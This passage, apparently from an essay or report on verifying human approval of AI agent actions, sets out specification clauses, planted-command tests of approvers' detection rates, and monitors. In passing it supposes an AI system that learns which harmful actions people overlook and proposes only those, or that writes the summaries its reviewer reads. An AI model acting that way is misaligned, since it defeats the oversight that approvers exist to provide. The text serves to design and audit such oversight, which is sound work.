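2. Refusal. If the answer is "no" at any point between her and the machine, nothing runs, whatever the AI system's policy. For every π in Π and every variable N in {H, M, C}: P^π(X ≠ nothing | do(N = no)) = 0.
3. Information. A fixed program v displays the actual action and the relevant state of the computer: I = v(A, S). Within a run, every directed path from the AI system's variables to H passes through A and then I. The machine runs either the displayed action or nothing: P^π(X ∈ {A, nothing}) = 1.
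4. Detection. For every kind of harmful action on an agreed list, she rejects at least a share q of the examples: P(H = no | do(A = harmful example)) ≥ q.
5. Adaptation. She rejects more when she learns that mistakes have permanently become more expensive: P(H = no | do(Ỹ = high loss)) − P(H = no | do(Ỹ = low loss)) ≥ δ, for an agreed δ above zero.
6. Fallback. A monitor sets L to 0 if the device shows signs of tampering, if she has answered too many prompts in a session, or if her recent detection rate is too low. Nothing runs in that case: P^π(X ≠ nothing and L = 0) = 0.

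The adaptation clause leaves out the purpose condition because the identity clause already excludes variables such as refitted forecasts, and because an approver who rejects dangerous commands on principle shouldn't fail the test.

If q is 85%, only direct approval, with a detection rate of 90%, can meet the whole specification out of the four arrangements compared earlier. Predicted approval fails the refusal clause because setting the reviewer's verdict to "no" doesn't stop the command. Summarised approval fails the detection clause, and it fails the information clause because an AI system writes what the reviewer reads. Habitual approval fails the detection and adaptation clauses. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the planted commands, would fail the detection clause by a wide margin.

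### What a verifier can check

A verifier can check the refusal, information and fallback clauses, because they concern software and devices. It would need a model of the whole route from the device to the machine, a proof that this model is a valid abstraction of the software in use, and a complete list of channels. If the AI system can send the approver an email that the model omits, the proof of the information clause establishes little about what she knows. Ammann raises the related problem that an outsider who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

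The identity clause needs records and the coin test. The detection and adaptation clauses need experiments on people, and Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for modelling people shows why. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so the world model can instead contain a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then prove the property for every behaviour in the set.

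For the refusal clause, the set can include every rule that the approver might follow, even "approve everything", because the clause sets her answer from outside. A limit on harm is different. If 10% of proposals are harmful and she might approve everything, the verifier can't prove any limit below 10%. If she rejects at least a share q of harmful actions, and a share s of all proposals is harmful, then

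share of proposals that are harmful and run ≤ s × (1 − q)

With s = 10% and q = 85%, the limit is 1.5%. The tests on people justify removing "approve everything" from the set.

This limit assumes that real harmful proposals are no harder to spot than the planted ones. An AI system that learned which harmful actions people overlook could propose only those. The verifier should therefore use the lowest detection rate among the listed kinds of action. Even then, the limit doesn't cover unlisted kinds.

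### Are tests on people too costly or improper?

Testing each approver separately would require many planted proposals. To show that a detection rate is above 85% when it is really 90%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, an auditor needs about 280 planted proposals for each kind of harmful action. The auditor could instead pool results from forty approvers who each see seven. If one proposal in 50 were planted, each approver would answer 350 prompts in all. The pooled result would describe the average approver, so it could miss a careless individual.

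Soares and colleagues address the same difficulty in causal research more generally, where cost or ethics often rules out an experiment. They propose learning from trials in similar settings, such as another hospital, and require researchers to state which family of problems the settings belong to. A small company could use detection rates from a larger one with the same display and similar tasks and workloads. The small company would have to defend the comparison, and someone would still have to run the original trials.

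To run the tests properly, the auditor must ensure that planted commands never execute, and can have approvers agree in advance that some proposals will be tests. Knowing this may make approvers more careful, but if the tests continue for as long as the system is in use, that extra care becomes part of the arrangement and the measured rate still applies. The auditor can also report results for the group, to assess the arrangement and not individual approvers.

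The adaptation test is harder to run, because nobody should switch off a company's backups to see what its staff do. A simulation avoids the danger, but people may not care about simulated losses. An auditor could instead study changes that happen anyway. For example, when a project moves from a test environment to live customers, mistakes do more damage, so an attentive approver should reject more commands. Other things change at the same time, such as the kind of commands the agent proposes, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment.

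An operator that rejects all such tests can still offer the other clauses. It could then truthfully claim that nothing runs without the named person's answer, but not that harm is limited or that the answer reflects a judgement about the command. For low-stakes, reversible actions, the weaker claim may well be enough.

### Will the label go out of date?

Labels can go out of date within months. A July 2026 specification that treated the permission click in Claude Code as the user's decision would have been wrong for some new sessions in August, after a classifier became the default reviewer. Repeating the proof of the refusal clause would have exposed the change. The proof fails once the classifier can let a command through, because setting the person's answer to "no" no longer guarantees that nothing runs.

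The greater danger is that somebody updates the world model together with the software, so that H now stands for the classifier's verdict and the proof succeeds again. To prevent this, the specification can require the named person's approval, under the existing identity clause, for any change to that clause. A new tool could still replace the old interface, but only after she had agreed to it.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that verifying a system once after training is inadequate when its surroundings change. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a warehouse. Its world model predicts that the route is safe but has no data on the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. Delgrange also describes methods that accept a new policy only if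 it is an improvement in every world model consistent with the data. A developer could likewise treat a new approval interface as uncertified until the system has passed the clauses again. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that the existing methods need extensive data and don't scale to general settings.

Ammann also wants software to check, while a system runs, whether new observations fit the world model. Such a monitor could detect approvals that arrive faster than anyone can read the proposals. It would be less likely to detect an approver who waits a plausible ten seconds and clicks "yes" without reading, so the planted proposals have to continue.

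ARIA's programme aims to make AI safe to use in domains that now require a person to oversee every step. If it succeeds, people may approve few individual actions, and their main decision may become whether to accept a specification. ARIA also expects AI agents to help people write specifications, so an auditor would have to ask the same questions about the signature on the specification: who signed, whether refusing to sign would have stopped the system, and whether the signer understood what the document allowed.
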